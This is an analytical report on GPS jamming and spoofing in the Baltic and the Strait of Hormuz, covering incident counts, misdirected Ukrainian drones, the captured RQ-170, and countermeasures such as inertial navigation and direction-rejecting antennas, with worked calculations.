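*Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (Dagens PS, 2026) reports that a measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm had registered 30 cases of GPS jamming or spoofing so far that year, compared with 16 in all of 2025 and 11 in 2024. These figures do not include the length of each case. The captain of a cargo ship told Dagens PS that outages used to last about 20 minutes, but that on 29 July he had no reliable signal for a whole day between Gdańsk and Gotland.

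Identifying the source of GPS interference is harder than counting incidents, even with many receivers. From 21 to 23 November 2026, aircraft near Stockholm reported unusually strong interference. Sweden's transport agency found no sign of a natural cause but declined to blame a state without specific evidence. A Danish naval officer suspected Russia, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) reports that an analyst instead attributed the interference to a ship in the Baltic that had switched off its tracker. Both explanations could be true if the ship was Russian, but neither has been publicly proved.

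### Counting ships near the Strait of Hormuz

Ships broadcast their satellite-derived position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so a false satellite signal can produce a false track. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* cites a monitoring company that found at least 1,000 affected ships after war broke out on 28 February 2026. Some of their tracks ran in straight lines across land. Another tracking company had followed 3,396 ships since 5 March and counted only 231 with suspicious positions, including a tanker apparently travelling at 102 knots (Pole Star Global's *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield*).

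The largest figure is 970 ships a day jammed in the strait in June, which an expert from Satellite Applications Catapult, a British technology centre, gave in evidence to the UK Parliament (The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026)). Those ships cannot all have been passing through. *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from UKMTO, the British office that collects security reports from merchant ships, implies 637 complete transits in the 30 days to early July, or about 21 a day. That count misses ships that had switched off AIS, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of more than 900 a day. The 970 therefore probably includes ships at anchor and elsewhere in the area, and a ship that stayed for a month could be counted 30 times.

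The National also reports that 98% of recorded GPS jamming worldwide happens in the Gulf. The figure might be true of one company's shipping data, but it is hard to reconcile with EASA's list, in which most of the 49 regions are outside the Gulf.

The trend is unclear too. In August, UKMTO said that reports of interference were below their March peak and that projectiles were the greater concern. The parliamentary evidence in November described a vast increase, but the two sources share no series of figures that can be compared.

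A ship can broadcast a false AIS position even if no one has deceived its receiver. Philenews' *Χάος στα Στενά του Ορμούζ* distinguishes jamming a ship's GPS from falsifying its AIS message. MarineLink's *Windward Maritime Report* (2026) describes a Chinese research vessel off the Philippines whose AIS showed it elsewhere. A false satellite signal is the likely cause when dozens of ships appear to jump to the same spot at once, but if only one does, its crew may have altered the broadcast.

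Iran is one possible source of the interference in the Gulf, but analysts quoted by The Insider said that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might also be interfering with signals to protect themselves from satellite-guided weapons.

### Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace

Within about 48 hours in March 2026, Ukrainian attack drones came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that officials and analysts considered Russian interference a likely cause, though Western officials described the incidents as accidents. A Latvian commander said the drone in Latvia had probably gone off course or been affected by electronic warfare.

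Ukrainian intelligence later said that Russia was sending the drones to the Baltic states on purpose (Forsal's *Ukraińskie drony spadły na kraje NATO. Sąsiad Rosji traci cierpliwość*). In May, the British newspaper The Telegraph described a method (summarised in ERR's *The Telegraph*) in which Russia first jams the drone's receiver, then sends a stronger false signal indicating a position deeper inside Russia than the drone's real one. The drone turns west to correct the supposed error and enters NATO airspace.

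The method is plausible, since researchers have brought down a hovering helicopter with false satellite signals. Ramsey Faragher, the head of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, told the newspaper that he could see spoofing in live data from the Estonian-Russian border. This is good evidence that Russia sends false signals there, but it does not show that anyone chose a particular drone's destination.

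The transmitter's location is also a problem for this account. The Telegraph attributed the redirection to a jammer in Kaliningrad, but Auvere is almost 700 kilometres away. Even at an altitude of 2 kilometres, a drone could receive a signal from a 30-metre mast only within about 200 kilometres. If a ground transmitter misled the drone near Auvere, it must have been closer, and Finnish authorities say that Russia has electronic warfare bases around St Petersburg. Faragher also mentioned evidence that Russia had tested jamming and spoofing from satellites, which would not be subject to this range limit.

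Ordinary navigation errors could have produced some of the same crashes. Ukraine was attacking targets up to 1,000 kilometres away, and a heading error of 3 degrees over that distance puts a drone 52 kilometres off course, enough to reach Auvere instead of Ust-Luga. A jammed drone that relied on motion sensors could drift that far without receiving a false position.

*Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*, UNIAN's summary of an August article in The Times of London, reports that electronic warfare may have sent at least about ten drones off course into Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania and Finland since March. The Finnish military counted about 2,500 drones launched against targets around the eastern Gulf of Finland in a single week. Ten strays would be 0.4% of that week's launches and a smaller share of all launches since March. A share this small could mean that the strays were a side effect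 of defending Russian ports, or that attempts to redirect drones usually failed, since drones that crashed in Russia or the sea would not appear in the count.

Officials disagree more about Russia's intent than about whether interference occurred. An Estonian colonel told the broadcaster ERR that Russian air defence activity was one reason for the diversions, and that Estonia had advised Ukraine to choose other routes. In August, Estonia's foreign minister described the incidents as part of a wider hostile campaign. A former senior official in Latvia's defence ministry said that Russia might have discovered that a few stray drones cause a lot of trouble at little cost. Russia accused the Baltic states of opening their airspace to Ukraine, which they denied.

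The drones' navigation logs could settle part of this dispute. Logs from a jammed receiver would show the position disappearing, while logs from a spoofed one would show a plausible but false position or a jump in the clock. Recordings of the raw signal at several places could also help locate the transmitter. Neither the logs nor the recordings would prove that Russia wanted a drone to cross the border, because spoofing meant to protect a port diverts drones and could send one across the border unintentionally.

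Some of the false signals Faragher described moved the receiver's clock by years or decades, which can crash the software. Such a crash would also be an attack on the computer's availability, even though the signal counts as spoofing. A drone with an independent clock could easily reject the false date.

### The captured American drone

Reports of redirected drones often cite the American RQ-170 surveillance drone that Iran obtained largely intact in December 2011. In the best-known account, Iran jammed the drone's control link, which made it return to base automatically, then sent false GPS signals that led it to land in Iran. The Czech technology site Živě.cz presents this account as fact and names a Russian jamming system as the probable tool, but also says nobody has explained exactly how the attack happened.

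The claim that Iran spoofed the drone therefore remains unconfirmed. The drone's intact condition is evidence that it came down gently, but it could also have malfunctioned and glided down. A spoofing explanation must also account for how Iran got past any encrypted military signals the receiver used, and how the drone landed safely on ground whose height its software did not expect. Without the drone's flight records or recordings of the signals, the case is not proof that anyone has steered a military drone to a chosen landing place.

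### Replacing satellite positions or protecting them

Operators have responded either by using a different source of information or by making GNSS harder to deceive. The table lists the main measures.

| Measure | Does it replace GNSS? | What is known of the results | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control through an optical fibre | Yes, the operator steers by camera | Ranges of about 20 km | Length of the cable |
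| Camera matched to terrain | Yes | Attacks almost 500 km from the operator, no published success rate | Cloud, darkness, changed terrain |
| Inertial navigation | For a limited time | Standard on airliners | Growing position error |
| Ground radio beacons | Yes, with other radio signals | Main short-term backup in European aviation | Coverage, jamming |
| Antennas that reject false directions | No | Effective in principle, but expensive | Number and direction of transmitters |

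The ranges for the fibre and camera drones come from ERR. They do not show how many drones reached their targets or how many would have failed if they had relied on GNSS. Ukraine hit distant ports despite the interference, including Primorsk, which burned for more than two days in March. Public reports do not describe how those drones navigated, so their success is not evidence for any particular method.

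A fibre-optic drone carries its commands and video through a cable that unrolls in flight, so radio jamming cannot disrupt them. Russia has also adopted these drones. They cannot be used against targets 1,000 kilometres away, where a drone has to navigate on its own. Federico Mantellassi of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research says jamming has become a key justification for adding artificial intelligence to weapons, so that they can navigate and sometimes choose targets without a radio link (Gaur, in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*).

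An antenna that rejects directions keeps GNSS but combines the signals from several elements so that those from one direction cancel. With two elements half a wavelength apart, the receiver can shift one element's signal by 47 degrees and subtract it from the other, which makes a transmitter at 75 degrees to the line between them disappear. A satellite at 60 degrees has a phase difference of 90 degrees and keeps

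2 · sin((90° − 47°)/2) = 0.73

of the amplitude that a single element would receive. An antenna with N elements can cancel up to N − 1 directions in this way. Four elements could reject three transmitters, so a dense network like the one Müürsepp describes might overwhelm a small antenna. A satellite close to a rejected direction also disappears.

Faragher expects such antennas to be the long-term solution once they are cheaper. In civil aviation, the responsible standards group has only just started to evaluate them, according to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026). The plan assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future. For the next three years it relies mainly on procedures, training and better use of ground beacons, while new receiver standards should require receivers to recover after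 they leave the affected area.

Ground beacons also depend partly on GNSS. EASA and EUROCONTROL report that, in very severe cases, interference has disrupted the flights that check the beacons' calibration.

The backups have mostly kept civil incidents from becoming accidents. In November 2026, a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio in Finland had to climb again because of interference, then landed on time from another direction. The captain sailing between Gdańsk and Gotland steered by hand with a magnetic compass after his autopilot stopped working. Steering this way was less precise and took an extra person. Some Baltic shipping lanes are also marked only electronically.

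Shore stations provide another check. Finland's traffic control company Fintraffic prevented eight possible groundings in 2025, though not all were necessarily linked to GNSS interference (Demokraatti's *Fintraffic* (2026)). There are few other figures on prevented accidents, and nobody can tell how many of these ships would have run aground without intervention.

### Road vehicles

GPS interference also affects ordinary drivers. A report by Polish researchers, described in Spider's Web's *Nowa fala ataków na sygnał GPS w Polsce. Nie ufajcie nawigacji*, advises people to follow road signs if their navigation sends them into a field, and to type in their address if a taxi app places them in the Baltic Sea. The researchers consider autonomous vehicles and farm machines more vulnerable because satellite positions are often essential to them. The researchers do not count affected cars, and a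 wrong position on a phone is not evidence that a self-driving car would leave its lane.

Evidence of attacks on LiDAR, radar and cameras comes from researchers' own experiments. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in 2020 that they knew of no open attacks, but their definition does not cover every kind of LiDAR or radar spoofing. It is unclear whether anyone has since maliciously deceived these sensors on a car in service. A lack of confirmed cases would not rule this out, because a car that brakes for a false obstacle may appear to have an ordinary software fault.

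How much such an absence could show depends on the chance of recognising an attack. If a fleet drives for n hours without a confirmed case, and investigators recognise a share p of all attacks, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, at most about

3 / (p · n)

attacks per hour. For 10 million hours and perfect recognition, this is one attack in 3.3 million hours. If investigators recognise only 1% of attacks, the limit is one in 33,000 hours, which would allow 300 attacks on the fleet. The calculation also assumes that attacks are independent and that future attackers will be no more active than past ones.

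Outsiders can detect GNSS interference with airliners because the aircraft broadcast a measure of their own GNSS quality, but cars do not broadcast the state of their LiDAR or cameras. The reports that UN Regulation No. 155 requires go to approval authorities, not to the public. A manufacturer may also keep an incident secret to avoid revealing a weakness. Failed attacks are the least likely to become known, since a laser that misses a sensor leaves no trace in the sensor's data.
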